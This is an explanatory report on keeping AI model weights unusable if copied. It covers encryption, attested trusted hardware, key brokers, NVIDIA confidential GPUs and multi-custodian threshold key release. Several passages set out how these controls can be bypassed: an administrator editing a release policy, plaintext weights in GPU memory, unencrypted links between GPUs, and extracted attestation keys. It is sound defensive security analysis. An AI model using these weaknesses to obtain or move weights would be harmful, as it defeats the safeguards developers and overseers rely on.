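# Making copied AI model weights unusable through encryption and attested hardware

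## What would make a copied model inert?

Weight encryption with attested hardware is a proposed way to protect advanced AI models from unauthorized use. The developer keeps the model's files encrypted everywhere except inside processors that have proved which software they are running. A separate service releases the decryption key only when certain rules are met, and in some versions several people or institutions must agree first. Someone who copies the encrypted files cannot run them without the key. The components come from confidential computing, a type of computer security that cloud companies offer to customers with sensitive data, such as hospitals and banks.

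### Why a copied file is the whole model

A large language model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training text well. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, mostly means multiplying the user's input by the weights, layer after layer. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, puts the number of weights in the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one consumer hard drive.

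*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organization RAND, explains why a thief should want the weights file more than anything else an AI company owns. The weights embody the chips, data and research that went into training, and RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the file avoids those costs but still needs computing power for inference, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), and the architecture, which is the plan of how the weights fit together. The architecture is a much smaller secret that many employees know, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights.

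Even a partial or degraded copy can be useful. Models still perform decently with their weights rounded to four bits, which would shrink the two terabytes above to half a terabyte. RAND also warns that in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input through only some of its parts, a quarter of the weights might carry dangerous capabilities. RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

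A copy also escapes nearly all the controls on a commercial model, because they are outside the weights. The provider's servers check the user's account, limit the number of requests, screen them for dangerous content and keep logs. RAND recommends that several people inside the company, including a senior executive, approve each new full copy of the weights. The copy does keep any refusals trained into the weights, but its holder can train them away. So a rule that the model may run only if some board or regulator agrees binds only the people who use the official deployment, unless the file is unusable without that agreement. Encryption is the obvious way to make it so, but ordinary encryption does not tie use of the file to anyone's agreement.

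### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Security engineers distinguish three states of data. Data at rest lies on a disk, data in transit moves across a network, and data in use sits in a computer's memory while a program works on it. Encrypting the first two is routine. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, notes that cloud systems typically decrypt data to process it, which leaves a gap in its protection.

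For a model the gap is unavoidable with normal hardware. A typical layer computes something like y = Wx + b, where x is the input to the layer and W and b are weights. The processor needs the actual values of W and b. Good ciphertext looks like random digits, and multiplying by random digits gives noise. (Methods of computing directly on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them not yet usable at the scale and speed of AI inference.)

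Disk encryption therefore helps against somebody who pulls a drive out of a rack or downloads the stored file without its key. On a running server, the operating system holds the key and decrypts the file for any program with the right permissions, and the plaintext weights stay in memory for as long as the model serves users. Whoever controls the operating system can read the file just as the inference program does, or copy the memory. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes weights as "merely files that must be decrypted and deployed in order to be used". It contrasts them with the master keys of certificate authorities, the bodies that vouch for the identity of websites. An authority can keep its master key permanently offline, but a developer serving customers has to keep the weights on machines connected to the internet.

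### Hardware that hides data from its operator

A trusted execution environment (TEE) addresses the third state. It is a part of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, whose memory and execution the hardware shields from all other software on the computer, including the operating system, and from the computer's administrator. The processor encrypts data before sending it to memory and decrypts it only for computation. It also disables debugging tools that would let an outsider watch the program run. A TEE that is an entire virtual machine, using technology such as Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, is called a confidential virtual machine. Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs) and similar accelerators, so the shielding has to cover those chips too. Nvidia's H100 is one GPU with built-in support for this.

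Shielding a program is of little use to a model's owner unless they can tell which program it is, and attestation lets them check. As the TEE starts, the hardware computes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the software it has loaded. Changing a single character of the software changes the hash. The hardware then signs a statement containing the measurement, using an attestation key that is supposed never to leave the hardware. A remote party who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature and compare the measurement with the one they expected. Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is secure, so an approved inference program with a flaw that leaks weights will still pass the check.

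The key broker is a service, often a cloud company's key management system, that protects the key to the encrypted file. It checks each incoming attestation against a release policy that specifies which hardware and software are allowed and whose approval is needed. If everything matches, the broker releases the key to that TEE. Otherwise, it withholds the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the effect as changing the requirement for decryption from knowing the key to having authorization under the broker's policy.

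### What "inert" means

A copy of the weights is inert when its holder cannot run it because it is encrypted and the key is withheld. Under this definition, the ciphertext needs no particular protection and can be copied freely, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic allow encrypted weights to be kept in ordinary cloud storage. RAND recommends 256-bit keys from its second security level upwards, and a key of that length has about 10^77 possible values, far too many to guess.

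The same encrypted file can be inert in a thief's hands and usable on an authorized server. If a thief stores the ciphertext and the key leaks three years later, the stolen copy becomes fully usable. The developer cannot prevent this by re-encrypting its own files under a new key, because the old key still decrypts the thief's copy. The definition also does not cover plaintext copies that someone took before encryption.

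That key is tiny, so it is easier to guard than the weights but also much easier to steal if that protection fails. RAND's recommendations for protecting weights rely partly on the weights' size. In one example, employees may run any code they like on the weights, but the server can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a terabyte would take about 285 years to leave. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long and would take a third of a second, and someone could also copy it onto a scrap of paper. Much therefore depends on who can reach the key, or the place where the TEE uses it.

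### Whom the scheme has to stop

Five kinds of people matter, and what separates them is their position:

- A remote thief breaks in over the network and copies files, but controls no machine that is authorized to run the model.
- An administrator with root access has full control of the operating system on the servers that do run it.
- An operator with physical access can open those servers, attach equipment to them or carry parts away.
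- A key administrator runs the key broker and can change its release policy.
- A leader, such as a chief executive or a government official, may have no technical access at all but can give orders to everyone above.

Ordinary encryption with careful key handling may be enough against a remote thief who only reaches storage. It fails against the root administrator, which is largely why TEEs exist. But an administrator who controls the keys can decrypt the weights without breaking any protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over the administrator's account of a model owner on Amazon's cloud. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, finds the key that protects them, edits the policy to grant themselves access, and decrypts the weights without involving the TEE. A leader could get the same edit made by asking an administrator.

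### Where the proposal comes from

In its post of 3 May 2024, OpenAI proposed six security measures. The first was to extend confidential computing from ordinary processors to AI accelerators. Weights would stay encrypted until they were loaded onto the GPU. Because each GPU would have its own cryptographic identity, a developer could encrypt the weights for particular GPUs or groups of them, so that only hardware belonging to authorized parties could decrypt the file. A copy would be inert on any other hardware. This was a direction for future work, and OpenAI called the technology nascent, noted that the versions for ordinary processors had had vulnerabilities, and wrote that success was "far from given".

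RAND's report followed within the month and made the idea part of a wider security plan. RAND announced the report in a newsletter, *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (30 May 2024). The report's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, catalogued 38 ways of stealing weights, and defined five security levels by the attackers each should withstand.

| Level | Attackers a system at this level should withstand | Selected measures for the weights |
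|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption in storage and across untrusted networks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Stronger encryption, with all keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No direct read access, even for authorized staff; access only through restricted interfaces |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing; weights in physically separate setups |
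| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, or only inside specialized tamperproof hardware |

The experts disagreed on many points, particularly at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder the top operations of the most capable states. RAND found overwhelming agreement on two points, one of which was confidential computing, but considered the technology not ready for production in mid-2024.

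For SL4, RAND sets three conditions for the TEE. It must protect against physical attacks, which RAND noted GPU TEEs did not do at the time. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the TEE and never leave it. The TEE may run only validly signed code that auditors have examined in advance. This code decrypts the weights, runs inference and outputs the model's response, but never the weights or the key. One of RAND's two storage options for SL5 goes further by keeping the weights, as well as their key, only inside a special-purpose device in a tamperproof enclosure. The device's hardware restricts it to running and fine-tuning the model.

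RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, still uses the levels but renames them "weight security levels". It adds a parallel scale for research secrets, which are harder to protect because people discuss and remember them. Companies' current levels are not public. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, guessed that most leading developers were between finishing SL2 and solidly reaching SL3.

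RAND's levels fit the list of five people imperfectly. They rank attackers mainly by skill and resources, with insiders such as disgruntled employees at SL3. A chief executive who instructs staff to copy the model does not clearly belong at any level. RAND's catalogue does include extortion, pressure through an organization's investors or partners, and military takeover. At SL4, RAND also wants employees to know how to report a senior official to someone outside the company, such as the FBI. But most of its analysis of states assumes a foreign government stealing in secret. RAND says that companies will have a significantly harder time in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against targets on their own soil.

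Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's condition about keys as effectively requiring the key service to run inside the TEE along with the model. This helps prevent theft because no administrator ever handles the key. But if the key exists only in the machine that runs the model, outside parties can't make its release depend on their consent. A broker in a separate TEE, with a policy controlled by the outside parties, might both protect the key from theft and let them withhold it. This would not strictly meet RAND's condition, because the key would have to travel from one TEE to another.

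## How does an encrypted model start on attested hardware?

Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a reference design in June 2025 in which a developer runs a model on servers that belong to someone else, usually a cloud company. They assume that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the server's operating system, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. The design allows the key broker to run in several places. The steps below put it on a separate machine, because that would let outside parties withhold the key.

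### From storage to the first output

1. The developer generates a random data key and encrypts the weights and the architecture with it, using a standard cipher such as AES-GCM. Someone who steals this file has terabytes of apparent noise. The plaintext file left over from training is a much better target, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying it once the encrypted copy exists. The alternative is to train the model inside a TEE as well, so that no plaintext file ever exists outside one.

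2. The key broker encrypts the data key with a second key, which stays inside the broker. Engineers call this envelope encryption and say that the second key "wraps" the first. The developer can store the wrapped data key right next to the weights. A thief who takes both still needs the second key, and a well-built broker never outputs it. The broker only unwraps data keys for callers that satisfy its release policy.

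3. The cloud company starts a confidential virtual machine from an image file, which contains an operating system, the inference software and a program for contacting the broker. The image must contain no secrets, because anyone with the file could find them by taking it apart. A thief who copies it gets a general-purpose program for loading models. They can boot it on their own hardware, but it will still have to ask the broker for the data key.

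4. The hardware measures the software. During boot it hashes the early boot code, the operating system and the inference program, and records the results where the software can't rewrite them. Suppose a thief has added a line to the program that saves the decrypted weights to disk. The altered program boots normally, but its measurement is different.

5. The virtual machine contacts the broker over an encrypted connection that runs through the untrusted host. The broker sends a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before. The virtual machine generates a one-time pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key stays in shielded memory. An eavesdropper learns at most a random number and a public key, and neither decrypts anything.

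6. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and the one-time public key. The GPU signs a report about itself. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *EnclaveX*, describe how an NVIDIA GPU includes the challenge it received in the signed report. A thief can record these reports and send them to the broker later, but the challenge will be out of date. Even a careless broker would encrypt its answer with the old public key, and only the original virtual machine ever had the matching private key.

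7. The broker checks the evidence against its release policy. In the version that NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes, the broker forwards the reports to an attestation service. That service compares the measurements with a list of known-good values and asks NVIDIA's or Intel's own online service to check the parts that concern their chips. A thief with an altered program fails on the measurement, and a thief with an ordinary computer has no genuine signature to offer. A policy could also demand approval from several custodians here.

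8. The virtual machine sends the wrapped data key. The broker unwraps it, encrypts it with the one-time public key and sends it back. The host relays this message and could keep a copy, but only the private key in shielded memory will open it.

9. The virtual machine fetches the encrypted weights, decrypts them in its shielded memory and sends them over an encrypted link to the GPU, which stores them in a protected part of its own memory. A user's prompt arrives, the GPU runs it through the layers, and the model outputs its first token. Somebody watching the disk, the network or the link between the chips has seen only ciphertext. But the weights are now in use inside the TEE, so a thief can still try to break in there, or look for a flaw that makes the approved program hand them over.

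The broker takes part only when a model starts. Once the virtual machine has the data key, it can serve users for months without requesting it again, so refusing later requests doesn't stop a copy that is already running. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the broker offline by default and connecting it only when a model has to start, which gives an attacker much less time to try their own requests. They also want the developer to log every decryption to help trace illicit ones.

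In NVIDIA's version of step 7, each release depends on the chip manufacturers' servers, but Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential computing software, notes that a verifier can check an H100's report offline. An offline verifier depends less on NVIDIA's servers, but it may miss that NVIDIA has revoked a compromised chip's certificate.

### From a key in the chip to a signed report

Steps 6 and 7 depend on signatures that an attacker can't produce in software. A valid signature shows that the signer held a certain private key, and a certificate is a signed statement of who or what that key belongs to. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) traces the chain of certificates for NVIDIA's H100.

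During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a different secret device identity key into fuses on each GPU, and nobody can change it afterwards. When the GPU boots, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware (the built-in software that runs the chip) to derive a new key pair, the attestation key. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which signs the reports. A GPU with altered firmware should therefore end up with a different attestation key.

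A verifier receives a chain of five certificates, for the attestation key, the device identity key, the NVIDIA authority that provisioned the chip, the GPU model, and NVIDIA's self-signed root. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also asks an NVIDIA server whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. After these checks, it requests the report, which has 64 records with hashes of firmware and settings. It downloads NVIDIA's signed list of allowed values for that version of the driver and firmware, and rejects the GPU if any record doesn't match.

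NVIDIA (2025) states in its August release notes that a GPU in full confidential mode accepts no work until the verifier or the user sets a "ready" bit. In the mode for developers' debugging tools, that bit is already set. Attestation will reveal that a GPU is in this debugging mode, but a customer who skips attestation could load weights onto the GPU without noticing.

Intel's processors use a similar chain. According to Schambach and colleagues, a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX gets a report from a trusted module on the host and passes it to the quoting enclave, a small separate TEE. The quoting enclave signs the report with its attestation key, which an Intel provisioning key has signed. The verifier then checks the result using Intel's certificate service.

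A valid chain shows that a genuine chip is running known software, but not where the chip is or who owns it. If the release policy accepts any genuine H100 with the right software, a thief who buys one can start the model in their own building, where only the TEE protects the weights. But the device certificate identifies the individual GPU, so a policy can list the particular chips it accepts. This would be close to OpenAI's proposal to encrypt weights for specific GPUs. This approach still fails if somebody extracts an attestation key from a listed chip, since they can then forge its reports.

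### Why the code needs an audit and a reproducible build

Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe, so someone has to read the source code before the release policy accepts the program's measurement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party that relies on the program to be able to audit it. The program should also load different models without modification, so that auditors don't have to start again with each model.

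The audit covers source code, but the hardware measures the compiled program. Whoever runs the build, or an attacker who controls the build server, can insert code that appears nowhere in the source. An attacker can also target the build tools. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk which showed that tools for building one kind of TEE program were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

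A reproducible build solves most of this. Given the same source and tools, it always yields exactly the same file. One party builds and publishes the program, the others build it themselves, and everyone compares the results. Compiling the code, packing it into a container and turning the container into a measured image must all be reproducible, because a stray timestamp at any stage changes the hash. Where that isn't feasible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source, or relying on a build that a third party has checked. Both are weaker because they depend on an analyst noticing the problem.

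NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets less strict requirements for ordinary deployments. In these, the parties agree on signed files, measured builds, permitted network connections and a release policy, without unrestricted access to each other's source code. NVIDIA reserves source review and evidence of reproducible builds for high-assurance deployments.

The need to trace the loading program's hash back to audited source depends on whom the scheme is supposed to stop. A developer who wrote the program mainly has to worry about its build servers and third-party libraries. A regulator or an outside board with a veto over starting the model is in a much weaker position, because the developer wrote the program they are approving. If they approve a hash that they can't trace to audited source, the program might write the plaintext weights to a disk on the first approved start, and the developer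 could then run the model without their approval.

Auditors can't currently rebuild all the software. Gu and colleagues point out that most of NVIDIA's confidential computing software is closed, including GPU firmware and parts of CUDA, the software that lets programs use NVIDIA's GPUs. Auditors can confirm that a closed component is the one NVIDIA published, but they have to trust NVIDIA about what it does.

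The measurement also has a limited scope. Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, a system for deploying software across many machines. Schambach and colleagues warn that after the hardware has measured a confidential virtual machine and found it correct, a Kubernetes administrator can still open a command line inside it with full privileges. Their own system, *EnclaveX*, therefore also measures the AI application and releases the key to that application, so that the administrator can't reach the key. It also disables the operating system's functions for copying out memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image and adding only the components the program needs, which also leaves less code to audit.

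### Inside NVIDIA's confidential GPUs

NVIDIA has published only outlines of how its GPUs protect data, so Gu and colleagues, who work at IBM Research and Ohio State University, had to work out much of the design themselves. They added logging to the open-source parts of the driver, replaced libraries that the closed parts call with modified versions, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. Their server had eight H100s, but its software let them attach only one to a confidential virtual machine. Some of their account is inference. For example, an NVIDIA talk and the patents differ on which security processor handles attestation.

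The GPU can't protect a model by itself. It needs a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, where NVIDIA's driver runs. On the GPU, four kinds of component do the security work:

- The Foundation Security Processor boots first. It checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware of the GPU System Processor and then starts it.
- The GPU System Processor manages the GPU. It agrees on a master secret with the driver, and both sides derive all their session keys from that secret.
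- SEC2, or the Secure Processor, sets up the protected memory, checks signed commands and erases memory after use. According to the patents, it also produces the attestation reports.
- The copy engines move bulk data such as weights, and encrypt or decrypt it when it crosses the boundary of the protected memory.

NVIDIA calls the protected memory the compute protected region. It takes up most of the GPU's memory, and the host can't read it. Once the GPU's computing units have accessed the region, the hardware blocks them from all memory outside it, so a malicious program on the GPU can't copy the weights directly to unprotected memory. The copy engines can move data out, but they encrypt it. Before a reset makes the memory visible to the rest of the computer, SEC2 wipes it and deletes the session keys.

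The host also loses access to nearly all the GPU's control registers, the small storage cells through which an administrator normally configures the chip. Gu and colleagues read about 4.2 million register addresses with confidential mode off and then on. The share that returned a value other than zero or an error fell from 7.94% to 0.02%, or 1,042 addresses. NVIDIA doesn't document what most of its registers do, and Gu and colleagues want the company to explain why these have to stay exposed.

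The weights take a detour to the GPU. The processor prevents every device, GPUs included, from reading a confidential virtual machine's memory. NVIDIA gets around this with a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary shared memory that the driver, the GPU and the host can all read. The driver encrypts a piece of the weights with a session key and puts the ciphertext in the buffer. A copy engine fetches it over PCIe, the standard connection between processors and GPUs. The engine then decrypts the piece, checks that nobody has altered it and stores it in the protected region. Data going the other way has a separate key. In total, Gu and colleagues found 44 session keys on an H100:

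| Component | What its keys protect | Number of keys |
|---|---|---|
| GPU System Processor | Commands, replies, memory transfers and error reports | 6 |
| SEC2 | Signed or encrypted work sent to SEC2, including orders to erase memory | 6 |
| Copy engines | Bulk data, with separate keys for each of eight engines, each direction, and applications or the operating system | 32 |

Each channel through a copy engine also has counters that go into the encryption and advance with every message. If an attacker resends old ciphertext, the counter no longer matches and the GPU rejects it. If the counters run out, transfers fail. The normal remedy is to replace the keys, but according to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, this wasn't supported in the mode that connects several Hopper GPUs (the H100's chip generation). The operator then has to restart the virtual machine and go through the key release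 again, including the custodians' approval if the policy requires it.

Gu and colleagues found that some control signals and metadata cross the link unprotected. They couldn't fully observe the path that carries the weights, because closed parts of CUDA handle it. They saw CUDA fetch the copy engines' keys and inferred that it uses them to encrypt bulk data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) supports this inference. It reports that when 8.25 gibibytes moved from a GPU to its host, calls to the decryption function covered 8.44 gibibytes. The test used the newer B200 and moved data in the direction opposite to loading, but NVIDIA has no obvious reason to encrypt only one direction.

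### Links between GPUs

The largest models don't fit in a single GPU's memory. The two terabytes of weights in the earlier example would fill at least 25 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and a version rounded to four bits would still need seven. These GPUs constantly exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between its chips.

NVIDIA at first supported only one Hopper GPU per confidential virtual machine. It later added a mode that gives one virtual machine eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches that connect them. This mode encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext, for performance reasons according to Gu and colleagues. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes NVLink as encrypted on both Hopper and its successor, Blackwell, but NVIDIA's release notes contradict this for Hopper. During inference, most of the exposed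 traffic is intermediate results, because each GPU normally keeps its own share of the weights. Software that copies weights between GPUs over NVLink would expose them too.

Blackwell adds encryption to NVLink, but the software for it arrived after the hardware. In August 2025, NVIDIA still limited the Blackwell B200 to one GPU per confidential virtual machine, a limit it described as temporary. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid were running models across eight B200s with encrypted NVLink traffic. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and they measured speed but did not test whether the encryption withstands an attack. In this mode, the switches cannot send one GPU's data to several others at once.

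The bounce buffer is still in use. A planned feature called Trusted I/O would let an approved GPU read the confidential virtual machine's memory directly, with encryption built into the PCIe hardware. The driver would no longer have to encrypt each item in software, and Gu and colleagues expect this to reduce the risk of leaving something unprotected by mistake. Trusted I/O needs support from the processor, the GPU and the operating system. Linux gained the first parts of that support in February 2026, but Asad and Grunseid still found bounce buffers in use on their B200s that June.

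NVIDIA advertises the Vera Rubin NVL72, from the generation after Blackwell, as the first TEE that spans a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every bus across its 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the NVLink connections between them. A developer could then keep a very large model inside one protected system, with no plaintext traffic between its chips.

### Are the weights encrypted in GPU memory?

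Published descriptions conflict on whether weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid write that confidential computing keeps weights encrypted on the processor, on the links and "in GPU memory". NVIDIA's article on confidential AI factories refers to "memory-encrypted AI workloads" on Hopper and Blackwell. Gu and colleagues write that code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory while the GPU works on them. Jain and colleagues agree, as does Edgeless Systems, even though it has a commercial interest in confidential computing.

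Part of the confusion comes from treating main memory and GPU memory as one. The processor encrypts the main memory of a confidential virtual machine, so NVIDIA's phrase is accurate for that memory. The GPU has its own memory, which on the H100 and B200 is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the GPU. According to Jain and colleagues, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs control who may read HBM but don't encrypt its contents.

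NVIDIA's release notes of August 2025 are the most specific evidence from the manufacturer, and they fit this account. In them, NVIDIA states that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts its traffic with external video memory, but makes no such claim in otherwise nearly identical descriptions of Hopper and the B200. The difference makes sense because external memory sits outside the GPU's package, where an attacker could reach the wiring much more easily.

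| Hardware | Processor to GPU | GPU to GPU | Weights in GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 (Hopper) | Encrypted | Plaintext in the eight-GPU mode | Plaintext behind access controls |
| B200 (Blackwell) | Encrypted | Encrypted in tests of June 2026 | Plaintext behind access controls |
| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | Encrypted | One GPU per virtual machine in August 2025 | Encrypted in external memory |
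| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Encrypted, according to VentureBeat | Encrypted, according to VentureBeat | Unconfirmed |

Jain and colleagues attribute the lack of encryption to speed. The GPU reads the weights from HBM each time it processes an input, and they consider decrypting them every time too slow. They don't measure the slowdown, and NVIDIA can encrypt a GPU's memory traffic in at least one product, the RTX PRO 6000.

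On an H100 or B200, anyone who gets past the access controls or reads the memory chips directly finds usable weights. Gu and colleagues say that the protection NVIDIA promises does not cover direct probing of the memory chips. They consider such probing technically difficult because the attacker has to open a dense, layered package and will probably destroy the chip.

It is unclear whether Vera Rubin encrypts weights while they are in HBM. NVIDIA says that its confidential computing now extends across the whole rack, and VentureBeat's "every bus" refers to data moving between chips, but neither claim shows that the weights are encrypted in HBM. Until NVIDIA confirms that they are, a developer planning to use Rubin should assume that its HBM also holds them in plaintext.

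## How can starting a copy require several parties' consent?

Commercial key brokers usually release a key automatically once attestation succeeds. *The On-Premises AI Dilemma* (Jaiswal, 2026) presents this as a selling point of the security company Fortanix, whose broker hands over keys "automatically, with no human in the loop". The cloud company CoreWeave advertises "automated trust decisions". Corvex (2026), another infrastructure company, instead leaves the keys with the model's builder, who checks the remote hardware and software before releasing any. All three aim to protect a customer's model from whoever runs the servers, so they need only the customer's consent.

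Passing attestation shows a machine is approved, but not that anyone has agreed to run this particular copy. A developer with a hundred approved servers could start a hundred copies of a dangerous model overnight, and an automatic broker would release the key for each one.

In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), a party can refuse a genuine attestation that doesn't meet its own policy. The model's owner decides whether to release the decryption key, and a client decides whether to send a prompt. They decide separately, though, and later clients use the model that is already loaded. Threshold release requires joint approval, because at least t of n custodians must take part before anyone can decrypt the weights.

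### Splitting a key into shares

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for dividing a key in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The developer picks a random number, here 3, and uses it as the slope of a line:

f(x) = 7 + 3x (modulo 11)

"Modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The key is the line's value at x = 0, and each custodian gets a different point on the line:

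- The first gets (1, 10), because 7 + 3 = 10.
- The second gets (2, 2), because 7 + 6 = 13, which leaves 2.
- The third gets (3, 5), because 7 + 9 = 16, which leaves 5.

Now the first and third custodians meet. From x = 1 to x = 3, the value changes by 5 − 10 = −5, which equals 6 modulo 11. This change covers two steps, so the slope is 6 / 2 = 3. They step back from x = 1 to x = 0 and get 10 − 3 = 7.

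The first custodian, acting alone, knows only that the line passes through (1, 10). For every possible key from 0 to 10, exactly one slope produces a line through that point. The developer chose the slope at random, so all eleven keys remain equally likely, and no amount of computing power will narrow them down.

To require t custodians, the developer replaces the line with a curve (a polynomial of degree t − 1) that any t points determine. For a real 256-bit key, the modulus is a prime larger than any possible key, and each share is about as long as the key.

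The developer in this example still knows the 7, so they could bypass the custodians. The custodians can prevent this by generating the key together. Each picks a random line and gives every custodian, themselves included, one point on it. Each then adds up the points they received. The sums lie on a new line that nobody has seen in full.

### Three ways to use a quorum

The most direct way to use the shares is to rebuild the key inside the TEE that needs it. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, although it protects users' prompts and the model's outputs rather than weights. Several machines each hold one share of a private key. When somebody disputes an output, a TEE has to decrypt the record and run the request again. Each machine independently checks the TEE's attestation before sending its share over an encrypted connection. The TEE rebuilds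 the key in memory, uses it, then erases it.

This leaves the complete key exposed to anyone who breaks into the TEE before it erases the key. If the key wraps the data keys of several models, the attacker gets all of those data keys. The custodians also depend on the software to erase the complete key, because a TEE that keeps it can start another copy even if they refuse.

Threshold decryption avoids rebuilding the key. Each custodian does part of the decryption with their own share and sends only the result. Using the small numbers above, suppose the developer has locked a data key with the number 2^7 = 128, which is 13 modulo 23. The 2 is public and the exponent 7 is the secret.

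1. The first custodian's share is 10. They compute 2^10 = 1024, which is 12 modulo 23, and send the 12.
2. The second custodian's share is 2. They compute 2^2 = 4 and send the 4.
3. The TEE computes 12² ÷ 4 = 36, which is 13 modulo 23, and unlocks the data key.

Nobody has sent or calculated the 7. The method works because the line's value at 0 is twice its value at 1 minus its value at 2. Squaring the first answer doubles its exponent, and dividing by the second answer subtracts that answer's exponent. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23, so the exponents can be calculated modulo 11. Anyone could work back from 12 to the exponent 10 with numbers this small, but no known method makes this practical on an ordinary computer when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. A real system also uses a different base for each data key, so that the answers for one model don't unlock another.

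The data key is still whole inside the TEE, because the processor needs it to decrypt the weights. An attacker who breaks into that TEE gets one model, but not the key that wraps the other models' data keys.

With either method, t custodians could also meet in private and decrypt the weights without a TEE. To prevent this, each share can be kept in tamper-resistant hardware that responds only to machines with a valid attestation.

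The other option is to keep one complete key in a broker and write a software rule that counts approvals. Custodians then hold signing keys instead of shares. This is easier to run, since the broker can replace a custodian without changing any encryption. But decryption doesn't mathematically require the signatures, so somebody who breaks into the broker can get the key without any approvals.

*Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) combines these ideas in a system that manages keys for programs running in TEEs. It describes two versions of the system's broker network. In one, every broker machine holds the same root key, which survives as long as one machine does but leaks if an attacker breaks into any of them. In the other, the machines hold Shamir shares, and an attacker has to break into t of them. In both versions, designated people give their approvals separately, by signing on a blockchain,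 and the broker machines follow the result. An attacker who controlled t machines could therefore get the key even if every approver had refused.

Splitting a key among machines doesn't necessarily mean that several parties must approve each run. EigenAI's machines release their shares to any TEE that passes attestation, which makes theft harder, but nobody has to approve a particular run. The term "threshold decryption" doesn't show whether approval is required either. DIDComm, a messaging standard, uses it for a draft feature that makes data, or the key to it, decryptable only after N of M approvals. That description fits all three designs, so a prospective custodian should ask where the whole key exists and who could use it alone.

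### Where the key broker runs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for a broker. The cloud provider's key service is the most convenient, and it may already be able to check the provider's attestations. But the provider has physical and network access to this service and could bypass its policy. An attacker who hijacks an administrator account can also edit the policy, as described earlier.

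The owner can instead run a broker on their own machine. They have to build it securely, protect a connection that may cross the internet, and write the code that checks attestations. A mistake in that code could let a thief's computer pass the check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this placement eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy. That seems too strong, since an intruder on the owner's machine could still edit it. This is probably the worst placement for joint control, because the owner can take the key without anyone else's consent.

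Putting the broker in the same TEE as the model satisfies RAND's condition about keys, but it leaves custodians with nothing they can withhold to stop a copy from starting. This design is also hard to build because some current confidential virtual machines have no permanent protected storage. On those machines, the broker would have to run continuously and keep the key in encrypted memory, where a power cut could destroy it.

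All of this assumes a single broker. If the key is divided, each custodian can run a small broker on their own machine, check the attestation independently, and send a share or a partial decryption encrypted with the TEE's one-time public key. Neither the cloud provider nor the model owner can then start a copy alone. But every custodian takes on engineering work that Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider challenging for one. They could all buy the same vendor's software, but then one flaw might compromise every broker.

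### Who can change the release policy

Suppose a broker holds a complete key and releases it after three of five custodians approve, but one administrator can edit this policy. The administrator could change "three" to "zero", request the key, and change the policy back. They could also replace three custodians' public keys with their own and sign all three approvals. A log would record the edit, but the administrator would have the key before anyone read the log.

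Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone allowed to edit the policy can technically decrypt the weights. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats its confidential computing design does not cover.

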